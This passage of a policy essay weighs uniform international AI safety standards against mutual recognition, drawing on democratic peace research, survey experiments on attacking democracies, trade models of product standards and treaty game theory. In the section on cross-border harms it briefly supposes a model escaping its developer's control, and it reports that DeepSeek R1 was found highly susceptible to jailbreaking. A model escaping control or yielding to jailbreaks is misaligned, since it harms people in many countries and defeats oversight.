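
Patrick McDonald's 2015 objection is more serious because, in his account, democracy plays no part in producing the peace. He argued that great powers build hierarchies after major wars, in which the winner shapes the governments of weaker states and keeps those states from fighting one another. If the US did both in Western Europe after 1945, the region would have become democratic and peaceful at the same time, but peaceful only because of American power. Researchers would then be right to adjust for hierarchy.

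The strength of this objection to the democratic peace depends on how researchers measure hierarchy. One measure is whether either state in a pair has a defensive alliance with a great power. This is crude, since a great power can dominate a country without an alliance and can have an ally it does not control.

### The missing mechanism

In 2003, Sebastian Rosato challenged the explanations for the democratic peace rather than the statistics behind it. One explanation, similar to Kant's, is that leaders who answer to voters avoid costly wars. Rosato replied that dictators also lose office, and sometimes their lives, after costly wars, so they have as much reason to be careful. Another is that democracies extend their habits of compromise to each other. Rosato cited American efforts to overthrow elected governments during the Cold War as evidence against this.

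Chan gives more reasons for doubt. In 2003, both main British parties supported invading Iraq, which left voters who opposed the war without a meaningful choice. The public also often rewards leaders for successful wars.

Goldsmith and colleagues argue for a narrower mechanism, in which a leader fears attacking a democracy when an opposition could take power and would benefit from exposing a mistake. The opposition can say that the target's government was legitimate, that negotiation might have worked, and that democracies are hard to beat. An attack on a dictatorship is easier to justify. The Iraq War fits this account reasonably well, because Iraq was a dictatorship and the main British opposition party did not object to the war.

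They illustrate the argument with Peru and Ecuador. By their coding, Peru never started a conflict with Ecuador while Peruvian politics was highly competitive and Ecuador was a democracy. Since their 1941 war, Peru has started three conflicts with Ecuador when Peruvian politics was less competitive. This is only one pair of countries, but comparing the same pair at different times holds their location fixed.

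This mechanism requires an effective opposition in the state that might attack and a democratic government in the target. Like Kant's mechanism, it does not depend on the two states having the same kind of government.

### Peace may come first

Peace may also cause democracy. Chan reports that some scholars think countries in a peaceful region, such as Scandinavia, are more likely to develop democratic institutions. A government that expects an invasion has reasons to keep a large army, concentrate power and treat its critics as traitors, and those reasons weaken once the danger passes. Douglas Gibler makes the related argument that settled borders both remove the most common cause of war between neighbours and make it easier for democracy to take hold.

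This is difficult to test, because peace and democracy tend to build up together over decades. Even the case of Peru and Ecuador could fit this explanation, since Peru's politics may have become more competitive when the border was calm. Peace could also help democracy to grow, and democracy could then help to preserve the peace. Someone who measured only the association would overestimate how much peace a country could gain by becoming democratic.

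### How strong would a confounder have to be?

No one can randomly assign governments to countries, so critics can always suggest another confounder. Imai and Lo therefore asked how strong a confounder would have to be to explain the whole association. Their method goes back to 1959, when the statistician Jerome Cornfield and several colleagues used it to argue against the suggestion that a hidden trait caused people both to smoke and to get lung cancer.

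In an invented example, democratic pairs have 10 wars in 100,000 dyad-years, and other pairs have 100 wars in the same number of dyad-years. Suppose that democracy has no effect and that border disputes cause all the wars. A pair with a border dispute goes to war in 1% of years, and a pair without one never does. There must then be border disputes in 1,000 of the democratic dyad-years and 10,000 of the others. Disputes therefore have to be 10 times as common among the other pairs to explain why those pairs fight 10 times as often.

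If pairs without a border dispute sometimes fight too, the imbalance in border disputes must be greater. Suppose these pairs produce about 5 wars in each group. Border disputes then have to account for 5 wars among democracies and 95 among the rest, so they must be 19 times as common among the rest. The imbalance has to be greater because adding similar numbers of wars to both groups pulls the ratio towards 1.

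The confounder must also have a strong effect on war. If border disputes made war only 5 times as likely, they could never produce a ratio of 10, even if every non-democratic pair had one and no democratic pair did. Written generally, with *R* for the observed ratio:

- the confounder's prevalence must differ between the two groups by a factor of at least *R*;
- the confounder must change the risk of war by a factor of at least *R*.

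Using the Cornfield conditions, Imai and Lo conclude that a confounder would have to be forty-seven times more prevalent in pairs of democracies than in other pairs of countries to explain away the association between shared democracy and the absence of war. They call this association at least five times as robust as the one between smoking and lung cancer.

If the confounder protects against war, the first condition's figure of forty-seven applies to the pairs that lack it. Suppose an alliance covered 99% of democratic pairs and 50% of other pairs. It would be only about twice as common among democratic pairs, but it would leave 1% of them unprotected, compared with 50% of the others, a ratio of 50. The alliance would therefore meet the first condition, but unprotected pairs would also have to fight at least forty-seven times as often as protected ones.

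The minimum strength a confounder needs to explain the result is much lower for militarised disputes, because the observed ratio is smaller. With a third measure of democracy, the ratio was 2.23, so a confounder needed a value of at least 2.23 in both columns of the table below.

| Candidate confounder | Difference in prevalence between the groups | Link with militarised disputes |
|---|---|---|
| Open capital markets | 1.28 | 2.10 |
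| National income | 4.45 | 1.18 |
| Dependence on trade | 2.41 | 0.47 |
| Similar voting at the United Nations | 0.81 | 1.67 |
| Great-power hierarchy, measured by alliances | 3.45 | 1.34 |

None of these factors, as measured here, can explain the association alone. National income differs greatly between the groups but is only weakly linked to disputes. Open capital markets are more strongly linked to disputes but differ too little between the groups.

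Some factors do meet the Cornfield conditions in smaller parts of the data. Imai and Lo divided the data by decade and by region, which gave 66 combinations of period or region, measure of democracy and type of conflict. Financial openness met the conditions in the 1980s. National income and financial openness met them in North America, trade dependence in the Middle East and similarity of interests in South America. Financial openness in North America failed a stricter test by Ding and VanderWeele. All five cases use the same measure of democracy and concern militarised disputes, with observed ratios of 1.36 or less. The conditions are only the minimum a factor would need to explain the association, so meeting them doesn't prove that it does.

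The method makes it hard to dismiss the democratic peace with a vague appeal to "other factors", but it has limits. The table tests one factor at a time, and wealth, alliances and settled borders could reinforce each other. Great-power influence could fail the test only because it is measured crudely. And a large ratio does not rule out reverse causation, since the association may be strong because peace helps to produce democracy.

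The ratio for wars is also based on very few events. Under the measure of democracy that gives 47.8, wars between democracies occur only in the 1970s, and the ratio for that decade alone is 6.8. Reclassifying one of the governments involved could change the overall ratio a great deal. The comparison with smoking is fair as to the size of the two ratios, but doctors also have biological evidence for what tobacco does to lungs, while researchers have not agreed on a mechanism for the democratic peace.

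### Would voters attack a democracy?

Experiments can at least test one possible mechanism, which is that the public is less willing to attack a democracy. In a 2013 study, Michael Tomz and Jessica Weeks described to 1,273 American adults a country that was six months from its first nuclear bomb. They randomly told some that it was a democracy and others that it was not, and also varied whether it was an ally and whether it was a major trading partner. They then asked whether the US should attack its nuclear sites. *Separate but Unequal*, a reanalysis by Rathbun, Parker and Pomeroy (2024), reports that support was 11.4 percentage points lower if the country was a democracy (95% confidence interval 5.9 to 17.0). About 1,000 of the same people later answered again with the type of government switched, and the difference was 11.5 points. Respondents found democracies less threatening and thought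 it less moral to attack them.

Even with random assignment, confounders can affect this experiment because respondents may infer other traits of a country from its type of government. When Dafoe, Zhang and Caughey repeated the experiment in 2018, they asked respondents what else they believed about the country. Those told it was a democracy were more likely to guess that it was rich, Christian, mostly white and friendly with the US.

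Rathbun and colleagues argued that race explained much of the effect. In their first survey, of 1,626 American adults, a third of respondents learned only whether the country was a democracy. The rest also learned whether its population was mostly white or mostly non-white. Among respondents who were told nothing about race, learning that the country was a democracy lowered support for an attack by 0.31 points on the survey's scale. Nearly all of this drop came from those who scored above the median for ethnocentrism (here, a sense that one's own culture is superior). Their support fell by 0.52 points, compared with a negligible 0.09 among the others. Ethnocentric respondents who were told that the country was mostly non-white did not support attacking a democracy any less than a non-democracy.

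A second survey, of 2,659 adults, tested only the non-white description. Democracy lowered support by 0.56 points without racial information and by 0.31 with it, so the effect was about 45% smaller. Rathbun and colleagues also reanalyzed the 2013 data and found that the effect of democracy grew with ethnocentrism, which they measured there through views on immigration and affirmative action.

Tomz and Weeks (2025) replied in *Race, Democracy, and Public Support for War*, using the critics' data. They objected that Rathbun and colleagues had split the respondents who received racial information into smaller groups and had not reported the overall comparison they had registered in advance. In that comparison, democracy lowered support by 0.31 points when the survey did not mention race and by 0.25 when it did, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The racial explanation also requires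 respondents to be more willing to attack a non-white country than a white one, but the survey found no significant difference.

They also checked whether the word "democracy" makes people think of whiteness. None of the respondents in the 2018 study mentioned skin colour when they described the country in their own words. When asked directly, only 16% of those who had read about a democracy thought it likely that the country was mostly white, though this was higher than the 6% among the others.

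Tomz and Weeks seem to be right on the main point, and the critics' larger survey supports them. Its respondents below the median for ethnocentrism were also less willing to attack democracies, by 0.40 points without racial information and 0.34 with it. So ethnocentric people do not account for the whole effect. Race may still change its size, since the reduction in the second survey narrowly missed the usual standard of statistical significance and met it among the more ethnocentric respondents.

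The dispute continues in studies of language. Rathbun and colleagues used word embeddings, which represent words as lists of numbers based on the contexts they appear in, and found that combining "democracy" with non-white terms made it less similar to "peace". Tomz and Weeks focused on a related test of whether democracy terms are closer to white than to non-white terms. When they replaced the critics' short list of racial terms with the US government's categories, democracy terms were closer to Black and Hispanic words than to white ones. In *Racialization of the democratic peace in foundational embedding models*, Kim (2026) also criticised the original method, but reached the same conclusion as Rathbun and colleagues using newer models. Texts can show which words people use together, but they are weak evidence about why a voter opposes an air strike.

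Another recent experiment, reported in the preprint *More Equal than Others*, suggests that race matters for other judgments about war. White Americans gave less support to a hypothetical invaded country if its people were mostly Arab or Asian, but not if they were mostly Black. Respondents' views of race also affected how strong they thought the country was.

The surveys make it more plausible that democracy has some causal effect on public opinion. They can't show how much governments listen to that opinion, and a respondent who opposes an attack in a questionnaire might change their mind after weeks of speeches in favour of it.

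### Joint democracy or likeness?

None of this evidence yet shows whether democracies avoid fighting each other because both are democracies or because any two states with similar governments tend to get along. The argument for a uniform AI standard would depend on the second explanation, since a standard that included China could not require its members to be democracies.

Researchers have also looked for peace between states that share a form of government other than democracy. Suzanne Werner studied disputes from 1816 to 1985 and reported in 2000 that politically similar states had fewer disputes with each other, even after she accounted for pairs in which both were democracies. In 2002, Mark Peceny, Caroline Beer and Shannon Sanchez-Terry divided dictatorships into those run by one person, by the military and by a single party. They found that no two military regimes and no two personal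 dictatorships had gone to war with each other since 1945.

But finding no wars in a small category is weak evidence. If a pair of states goes to war once in 5,000 years on average, a category with 5,000 dyad-years has a 37% chance of containing no war by luck. Many of these dictatorships were also poor or far apart, which made it harder for them to fight each other.

A study by David Altman, Federico Rojas-de-Galarreta and Francisco Urdinez separates the effect of democracy from the effect of similarity more directly. According to Ratner's *Checking In On Democratic Peace*, it used more than 33,000 yearly observations of pairs of neighbouring states, and measured each pair's average level of democracy and the gap between its members. On a scale from 0 to 10, two states that both score 9 are as similar as two that both score 5 or both score 1. If similarity alone brought peace, all three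 pairs should be equally peaceful.

The risk of war between two states fell as their average level of democracy rose. Pairs of clear autocracies were also unlikely to fight, though strongly democratic pairs seem to have done better. But similarity did little to prevent conflict when both states mixed democratic and autocratic features. Ratner suggests that peace may depend on each government understanding how the other makes decisions, which would be easier if both were clearly of one type.

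Public opinion in China also suggests that having similar governments is not what causes peace. Goldsmith and colleagues cite an experiment in which Chinese citizens, too, were significantly less willing to attack a democracy. If people favoured countries governed like their own, citizens of an autocracy should have been less willing to attack another autocracy.

Having similar governments may therefore help in some cases, but the level of democracy seems to matter more. Werner's result is the best support for a general effect of similarity, but it faces the same objections as the democratic peace because neighbours and allies often copy each other's institutions, and a dominant power may impose similar governments on all of them.

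### From peaceful democracies to common AI rules

Even if democracy does cause peace between democracies, adopting a common AI code would not give a country an opposition that could punish its leader for breaking a promise, or make foreign voters see that country as a democracy.

Even if states with the same safety rules share more information, keep more of their promises and have fewer quarrels, as an advocate of uniformity might argue, their good relations may have led to the common rules. Such reverse causation is at least as likely here as it is with peace and democracy. Officials find it easier to write common rules with governments they already trust, and companies press for them where trade is already heavy. The EU's member states had a common market and a common court long before they adopted the AI Act, so if they now cooperate well on AI safety, the Act may be only a small part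 of the reason.

A simple comparison of pairs of states with and without a common code could be misleading, as an invented example shows. Of 100 pairs of states, half are friendly and half are rivals. Friendly pairs keep their promises on AI 90% of the time and rivals 40% of the time, whether or not they share a code. If 40 of the friendly pairs but only 5 of the rival pairs adopt one, about 84% of the pairs with a code will keep their promises, compared with 49% of those without. The code seems to raise cooperation by 35 percentage points, but the whole difference arises because friendly pairs were more likely to adopt it.

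The bias can also run the other way. States sometimes write detailed common rules because they distrust each other, as the US and the Soviet Union did in their arms control treaties. If 40 rival pairs and only 5 friendly ones adopted the code, about 46% of the pairs with it would keep their promises, compared with 81% of the rest, so the same useless code would look harmful. Mutual recognition also has a selection problem, because a government is unlikely to accept another's approvals unless it already trusts the officials who issue them.

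A better test would compare how much the same states cooperated before and after adopting common rules. The most informative cases would be states that adopted the rules for some outside reason, such as having to adopt EU law to join the EU. A rise in cooperation that began before the rules took effect would suggest that trust came first.

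## Does mutual recognition push safety rules down?

Advocates of a uniform standard argue that mutual recognition can weaken safety rules by making states compete for developers. If approval in one state gives access to every market, developers can choose the most lenient regulator, a practice called regulatory arbitrage. Ship owners do the same when they register under a flag of convenience. The state with the laxest rules gains jobs and tax revenue, while people in other states suffer part of the harm the developers' systems cause. Stricter states then have a reason to loosen their own rules to keep developers from leaving, which economists call a race to the bottom.

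In a 2026 essay for United Nations University, *The AI Governance Arbitrage*, Tshilidzi Marwala compares developers who choose countries with looser rules to merchants who docked a few miles along the coast to avoid a king's tax. Marwala still recommends mutual recognition, but only of core safety standards and with shared definitions of unacceptable risk. The essay gives no data on how often developers choose countries for their looser rules.

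### A game between two states

Suppose that states A and B each choose strict or lax rules for their own developers. Strict rules cost a state 4, in compliance and lost business. Lax rules cause harm of 3 at home and 3 in the other state. Their losses are then:

| | B is strict | B is lax |
|---|---|---|
| A is strict | A loses 4, B loses 4 | A loses 7, B loses 3 |
| A is lax | A loses 3, B loses 7 | A loses 6, B loses 6 |

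If B is strict, A loses 4 with strict rules and 3 with lax ones. If B is lax, A loses 7 with strict rules and 6 with lax ones. A therefore prefers lax rules whatever B does, and so does B in turn. Each ends up losing 6, although each would lose only 4 if both were strict. This can happen even if both governments understand the danger, because choosing lax rules reduces a government's own loss by 1 and adds 3 to the other's.

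Let *c* be the cost of strict rules, *h* the harm that a state's lax rules do at home and *f* the harm they do abroad. A state acting alone chooses lax rules if *h* is less than *c*, but both states gain from joint strictness if *c* is less than *h* + *f*. The result therefore holds whenever *c* lies between *h* and *h* + *f*, as 4 lies between 3 and 6 in the example.

If all the harm stays at home, *f* is zero, so the cost of strict rules cannot be both above *h* and below *h* + *f*. Suppose strict rules cost 4 and lax rules cause harm of 6 at home and none abroad. Each state then chooses strict rules without a treaty. If the harm at home is only 3, each chooses lax rules and is right to do so. A uniform standard improves neither outcome, and if the states differ, it makes one of them worse off. For example, if lax rules would cause harm of 6 in A and 3 in B, A is better off with strict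 rules and B with lax ones.

The legal scholar Abiri (2025) disputes the cost of strict rules in *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, arguing that clear rules reduce uncertainty for companies and that a country gains little by deregulating to get ahead, because rivals catch up quickly. For example, the performance gap between American and Chinese systems fell from nine to two percent in thirteen months. A state that expected strict rules to cost it 2 instead of 4 would adopt them on its own, but governments can stay in the trap as long as they believe the cost is 4, even if it is really 2.

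### What recognition adds

Mutual recognition can create this problem where it did not exist before, but it cannot be the cause in this game because the two states have no agreement with each other.

Suppose that strict rules cost a state only 2.5, less than the harm of 3 that lax rules would cause at home. Each state would then choose strict rules on its own. But if the two states agree to accept each other's approvals, a lax state can attract developers from a strict one, gaining 1 while the strict state loses 1. If B is strict, A loses 2.5 with strict rules but only 2 with lax ones, because the developers it gains offset part of the harm. If B is lax, A loses 6.5 with strict rules and 6 with lax ones. Both states therefore choose lax rules, and each loses 6 instead of 2.5.

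Mutual recognition lets a developer move to country B and keep selling in country A under B's rules. Without it, the developer would still have to meet A's rules to sell there, so it would have much less reason to move.

### Harms that need a customer and harms that do not

The usual alternative in trade law is national treatment, under which each state applies its own rules to imports as it does to domestic products. The EU's AI Act works this way, since it covers models that companies place on the EU market, wherever they are based.

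National treatment protects people well against harms that a product causes where it is sold. For example, a chatbot might give its users dangerous medical advice, or a recruitment system might unfairly reject applicants. Suppose all the harm in the first game is of this type, and each state now sets rules for its own market. Strict rules again cost A 4, but they now prevent a harm of 6, with 3 from its own developers' products and 3 from B's. A therefore chooses strict rules, B does the same, and neither needs a uniform standard.

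A model can cause other harms even in countries where it has no customers. Criminals can use a model hosted abroad to attack a hospital's computers, or steal the weights of a badly secured model and run it anywhere. A model that escaped its developer's control could also do damage in countries where nobody had sold it. A state that refuses to recognise foreign approvals remains exposed to all of these harms. In the game, A still loses 7 if it is strict and B is lax.

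Openly published models are already hard to keep out of a market. CEPS (2026), a Brussels think tank, warns that Chinese open models are close to the frontier in capability but have weaker safeguards and are harder for Western regulators to reach. It cites tests in which the security company Palo Alto Networks found DeepSeek's R1, a model from early 2025, highly susceptible to jailbreaking (using prompts to get around a model's safeguards). The AI Act applies its full duties to open models with systemic risk, but fining the developer doesn't remove copies already downloaded.

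The EU's security requirements still give people in other countries some protection against stolen weights, but they bind only developers that want European customers.

The case for a common minimum is therefore strongest for cyberattacks, biological weapons, stolen model weights and loss of control. States can deal with most harms to users through their own rules, but they give up that protection if they agree to mutual recognition.

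### Recognition and national treatment in trade models

*A Comparative Institutional Analysis of Agreements on Product Standards* (Costinot, 2008) compares these two designs using an economic model of two identical countries with one firm each. Both firms sell the same good in both countries, and each can make a cheap version that pollutes or a more expensive clean one. The pollution harms people where the good is used, but buyers ignore their own small contribution to it. Each government cares about its own consumers and its own firm's profits. Since the governments can't write a treaty that foresees every product, they commit to a single general rule.

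Under mutual recognition, each government sets the standard for its own firm's products in both countries. Its standard is too lax because it counts the extra export profits from the more polluting version of the product but not the pollution abroad. Under national treatment, each government sets the standard for its own market. It then counts the pollution there but ignores the foreign firm's lost profits, which leads to an overly strict standard that Costinot calls "green protectionism".

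The equations also give the size of the two errors. Suppose the keenest buyer would pay $1 for the good and the clean version costs 10 cents more to make. Requiring the clean version is then worthwhile for the two countries together once each dirty unit causes about 13 cents of harm. Governments require it at 9.5 cents under national treatment, but only at about 30 cents under mutual recognition. National treatment therefore gives the better result when the harm is between 13 and 30 cents, and mutual recognition does better between 9.5 and 13. Below 9.5 cents and above 30, the two designs lead to the same standards.

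Costinot's race to the bottom happens only if governments are willing to sacrifice their consumers' interests for their firms' profits. It may not happen under other forms of competition, but Costinot expects it wherever governments give enough weight to profits for political reasons. Even when the race happens, mutual recognition works better in the model than no standards.

Costinot also considers pollution that crosses borders. In this case, each government under national treatment ignores the damage that products used in its own market do abroad, so it sets a laxer standard, which offsets some of its excess strictness. If the damage abroad is very large, as it could be with a cyberattack, the standard may be too lax under national treatment as well.

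Grossman, McCalman and Staiger (2021), in *The “New” Economics of Trade Agreements*, are more favourable to recognition, but they start from different assumptions. In their model, many firms design versions of their products for two countries with different tastes, and designing two very different versions costs more. As long as a product affects only its buyer, the firms' own designs are best for everybody. Governments cause harm by using standards to drive foreign firms out of business and attract production to their own country.

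Mutual recognition prevents governments from using rules to favor local firms, because a foreign firm can always export what its own government has approved. National treatment does not prevent this, because a government can write a rule that applies to everyone but suits local firms. Mutual recognition only works this way if each government can approve at least two versions of a product and firms are free to export a version they don't sell at home.

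Recognition fails in this model when a product harms people other than its buyer. Firms then choose whichever accepted standard is most profitable. A government can help its own firms by slightly loosening the standard for exports, and foreign consumers bear all the extra harm. Grossman and colleagues suggest that governments negotiate standards only for products with severe harms of this kind and recognise each other's rules for the rest. States could make an exception if they proved a product was harmful. Even the negotiated standards would differ between countries, because tastes and costs differ.

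Neither model is about AI, and Grossman and colleagues leave out harms that cross borders without trade because the need for cooperation on them is obvious. Their advice still resembles a common minimum combined with mutual recognition. Such a minimum would limit how far states could loosen their rules, but many developers would probably seek approval in states that required nothing more. The level of the minimum would therefore matter far more than each state's right to exceed it. In Costinot's account, the EU combines recognition with "essential requirements" in this way, and governments still have an incentive to be lax about whatever those requirements leave out.

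### Strict markets can pull rules up

A large market can also pull standards up, because developers may accept strict rules to sell there. By 7 August 2026, five days after enforcement began, researchers had found 39 of the training-content summaries that the AI Act requires, according to AIAL's *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026). They thought another 20 models should have had one, so the law has changed the behaviour of some developers but not all.

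Developers could respond to strict rules by staying out of the markets that impose them. Fritz and Giardini, who compared 11 AI rulebooks, warned that differences between the rules would lead companies to give up whole markets. Their examples included Meta's delay of its AI tools in the EU and OpenAI's exit from China in 2024.

More recent data suggest that developers do not often delay or withhold models in Europe. GovAI's *Delays to Frontier AI in the EU and UK* covers 375 model releases by Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic between June 2018 and May 2026. The companies delayed or withheld 11% of them in the EU and 7% in the UK. Regulation seems to have been the main cause in 56 of the 68 cases. This was mostly data protection law, and GovAI found no strong evidence that the AI Act had caused any of the cases. In the first five months of 2026, the companies delayed or withheld none of their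 publicly released models in either market. The data end before the Commission could fine anyone under the Act's rules for general-purpose models, so developers may react differently once it can.

This evidence comes from a market that applies its own rules to foreign models. If the EU had promised to accept every other state's approvals, a developer could have obtained approval in a state with laxer rules and kept its European customers. The upward pull is therefore a reason to think that states can do without a uniform standard, but it does not support mutual recognition. An equivalence decision would preserve more of the pull, because the EU could revoke the decision if the other state loosened its rules.

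### Do developers move to laxer states?

There is little direct evidence that AI developers move to escape safety rules. Domnick, Compano and colleagues (2026), in *New evidence on startup relocation*, found that between 3.3% and 4.3% of venture-backed European startups relocate, and that 97% of those keep some operations at home. Their figures cover all industries and all reasons for moving.

The European Investment Bank's *Drivers of relocation by innovative EU startups and scaleups* (2026) draws on interviews with founders and executives of 71 companies in digital technology, biotechnology and clean technology. The companies moved mainly to reach larger markets and get more funding. Regulation was a further reason, and many in the sector saw the AI Act as a barrier that slows experiments. All 71 companies kept their technical and research work in the EU. Some interviewees objected to having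 different rules in each member state, which supports uniformity. The bank looked for companies that had moved, so its interviews can't show how many others stayed.

Other reports make regulation look more important. ITPro's *Startup founders lament 'regulatory friction' despite EU simplification efforts* describes a survey in which 24% of respondents had moved their headquarters because of regulation or were considering it, so the figure includes companies that may never leave. In Computer Weekly, the Norwegian business association Abelia says that several companies are looking towards the UK, where the AI Act would not burden them. A company with customers in the EU would gain little by moving, because it would still have to comply with the Act, but it would gain a great deal if the EU recognised British approvals.

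The AI Act also contains a small-scale version of the mechanism. EU member states run "regulatory sandboxes", in which companies can test an AI system under a regulator's supervision. Under the Act, participation is meant to have the same legal effects throughout the EU. *Operationalising AI Regulatory Sandboxes under the EU AI Act* (2025) predicts that providers will look for the least demanding sandbox, and that some countries will attract far more providers than others. It describes guidelines from the Commission as important for preventing this.

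### Do governments loosen rules to compete?

Governments have used foreign competition as a reason to regulate less. Abiri describes a 2025 attempt in the US Congress to ban state AI laws for ten years. Supporters warned that the country would otherwise lose the AI race to China, but Congress did not enact the ban. At a summit in Paris that year, Vice President Vance warned that excessive regulation could kill the AI industry just as it was taking off. The law firm King & Spalding describes the EU's amendments to the AI Act, which postponed the high-risk rules, as an attempt to promote innovation.

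None of these governments had agreed to recognise another's approvals of frontier models, so competition between states can evidently put pressure on safety rules without mutual recognition, as in the first game. It is harder to tell how much the competition changed anyone's mind. Some politicians and companies would oppose regulation anyway, and competition with China is a convenient argument for them. Abiri thinks the race narrative persists largely because it serves their interests.

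### Learning from different rules

A variety of rules can help governments find out what works, even if lax states cause some harm. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* lists reduced regulatory experimentation, long negotiations and limits on sovereignty among the drawbacks of international coordination. In *Bridging the Global Divide in AI Regulation*, Park (2023) argues against "one-size-fits-all" rules and proposes that national institutes test models to common standards and accept each other's results.

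The US is an example of such variety. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* compares state bills with foreign laws up to June 2026 and calls the states laboratories for AI legislation. The University of Exeter's *EU’s AI “guardrails” cannot absorb rapid changes in technology, study warns* quotes Dr Trein, who thinks the EU's system has become so heavy that repealing parts of it is easier than adjusting it to new evidence. Trein thinks the American approach leaves more room to learn, partly by accident.

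Governments can learn from differences in national rules only if they can trace results to particular rules. This is difficult with frontier models, because developers often offer the same model everywhere, and a state may have few incidents because of another state's requirements. Procedural rules are easier to compare. Officials could check, for example, whether a 15-day deadline for incident reports produces better information than a shorter one. Mutual recognition could also make comparison harder, since few developers would follow the stricter rules if they could avoid them.

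With a uniform standard, every state could make the same mistake. In *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation*, Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari (2025) modelled one company that builds a general-purpose model and another that adapts it for a specific use. They found that a weak safety rule for only the second company can make the finished product less safe.

A simplified version of their model, with invented numbers, shows how. The two companies share revenue equally, and a safer product earns more. Without regulation, the builder brings the AI model to a safety level of 0.5 and the adapter adds another 0.5, for a total of 1. A new rule then requires adapters to deliver a product with a safety level of at least 0.8. The builder now spends nothing on safety, because the adapter has to reach 0.8 regardless. The builder loses 0.2 in revenue but saves 0.25 in expenses. The product's safety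 falls from 1 to 0.8, the minimum the rule allows.

Laufer and colleagues found that suitable standards for both companies can avoid this effect and even leave both better off. A government that regulated only adapters could discover its error by looking at a country that also regulated builders. If every country had the same rule, it could not make that comparison.

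## Which kind of agreement do more states join and keep?

An agreement on AI safety can reduce cross-border harm only if the states that matter join it and keep their promises. Political scientists describe agreements by their depth, which is how much members have to change, and by participation, which is how many states join. Many believe that negotiators must give up some of one to get more of the other. If they are right, a strict uniform standard would attract few members, and an agreement that every state would sign would change very little.

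### Easy promises and hard ones

Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996), in *Is the good news about compliance good news about cooperation?*, measured a treaty's depth by how far it requires its members to depart from what they would have done without it. The paper was a response to scholars who had noticed that states mostly comply with treaties, even though hardly anyone punishes violations. They blamed most violations on vague wording, weak administration or unexpected events, and concluded that advice and discussion work better than sanctions.

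Downs and colleagues replied that governments choose which treaties to write, so high compliance may only mean that the treaties require little. The nuclear arms treaty SALT II, for example, cut the number of launchers but let each side's total number of nuclear weapons grow by 50 to 70 percent, which was close to what both sides had already planned.

They also modelled two countries that each start with a tariff of 100%. As the agreed cut gets deeper, the gain from cheating grows faster than the gain from the treaty. Each country can protect a 5% cut by threatening to suspend the treaty for two periods if the other cheats, but even a threat to end the treaty permanently cannot protect a cut of more than about 37%. The exact figures depend on invented inputs, but the same reasoning applies to AI. A government needs little pressure to keep a promise that its developers will publish safety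 documents they already write, but would need far more to keep a promise to hold back a profitable model that a rival country might release.

One way to get a deep agreement is to admit only states that will seldom be tempted to cheat. Downs and colleagues asked whether states must choose between depth and wide membership, and answered, "We do not know." Two years later they were more confident, arguing in *Managing the Evolution of Multilateralism* that organisations that start small tend to become deeper than those that start with many members.

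### Why states stay out

A state may also stay out because it benefits from the others' efforts either way. Barrett (1994), in *Self-Enforcing International Environmental Agreements*, modeled treaties that no outside authority enforces and found that they achieve little when many countries share the resource they are meant to protect.

*On International Cooperation* (Harstad 2024) gives a simple version of the argument, shown here with round numbers. Each step of effort by one state is worth 1 to every other state, and a state gives up *x*²/2 to make *x* steps. Members each make the number of steps that is best for them as a group, which is one fewer than the number of members. Outsiders make no effort.

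| Members | Steps by each member | Payoff from staying | Payoff from leaving |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 0.5 | 0 |
| 3 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 4 | 3 | 4.5 | 6 |
| 10 | 9 | 40.5 | 72 |

With four members, each gains 9 from the other three's efforts and loses 4.5 through its own, for a net gain of 4.5. If one leaves, the remaining three cut their effort from three steps to two, but the leaver is still better off because it gains 6 and loses nothing. Members have the same reason to leave any group larger than three, even though the members of a large group would gain enormously by staying in it.

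Real treaties often have far more than three members, so this model leaves something out. *A Theory of International Co-operation* (Barrett, 1998) found that three countries are too many to cooperate on some problems, while even 200 can cooperate on others.

Less ambitious bargaining can also increase membership. If members count each other's gains at only half their value, Harstad's formula allows five members instead of three. Each still takes two steps, because there are more partners to benefit, so total effort rises from 6 to 10. *A dynamic analysis of international environmental agreements under partial cooperation* also favours loose agreements with many members over tight ones with few, even though the loose ones don't last as long.

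These models treat all countries as alike, but for AI it matters more which countries join than how many do. An agreement among fifty countries without a frontier developer would have little effect, whereas one between the US and China alone would cover most of the strongest AI models.

### Three states that want different rules

Gilligan (2004), in *Is There a Broader-Deeper Trade-off in International Multilateral Agreements?*, showed that the supposed trade-off between depth and participation often rests on the assumption that all members must adopt the same policy level. To see why, suppose three states, A, B and C, would choose strictness levels of 2, 5 and 8 for themselves. Each state gains 1 for every step by which another tightens its rules and loses 1 for every step by which another loosens them. It also loses *d*² if it moves its own rules *d* steps from its preferred level.

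| Agreement | A | B | C | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2 | 5 | 8 | 15 |
| One level for all three, set by majority vote | 5 | 5 | 5 | 15 |
| One level for B and C, halfway between them | 2 | 6.5 | 6.5 | 15 |
| Different levels for all three | 3 | 6 | 9 | 18 |
| Different levels for B and C | 2 | 5.5 | 8.5 | 16 |

If all three must have the same level, B's preferred level wins the vote. Leaving A out raises the level from 5 to 6.5, which is the trade-off Downs and colleagues had in mind. A would not sign the three-state version anyway. It would lose 9 from tightening by three steps and another 3 from C loosening its rules to match.

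If the agreement sets a different level for each state, each can move one step beyond its own preference. It loses 1 by doing so and gains 2 from the other two states. If A stays out, B and C can gain only from each other, and the best they can do is move half a step each. Admitting A, the laxest state, therefore makes B and C stricter. As Gilligan points out, letting clean countries pollute more does not make a treaty more attractive to a reluctant polluter.

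Gilligan's own example has five states and a more elaborate bargaining process. Without a treaty, four of the states would each emit 1 unit of pollution and the fifth would emit 2. A treaty among the first four leaves total pollution at about 3.5. When the fifth joins and accepts a modest cut, the total falls to about 2.2, and three of the other four cut their pollution further.

The fifth state would still prefer to stay outside and benefit from the others' cuts. It joins because Gilligan assumes that one refusal blocks the treaty for everyone until the next round of talks. He calls this assumption a limitation of the model. An AI agreement could include a similar condition by not taking effect until the US and China have both ratified it, but the other members would have no agreement while they waited.

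Gilligan tentatively reads the EU's shift from harmonisation towards mutual recognition as a way around the trade-off, since the members had become too diverse for identical policies. The model does not fully support this reading. In the model, every state promises to be stricter than it would like, though at different levels. The Kyoto Protocol, the 1997 climate treaty, worked like this, with a separate emission limit for each country that took one on. Mutual recognition alone does not require any state to tighten its standards. A, B and C could accept each other's approvals and keep their standards at 2, 5 and 8, or lower them as developers moved to A.

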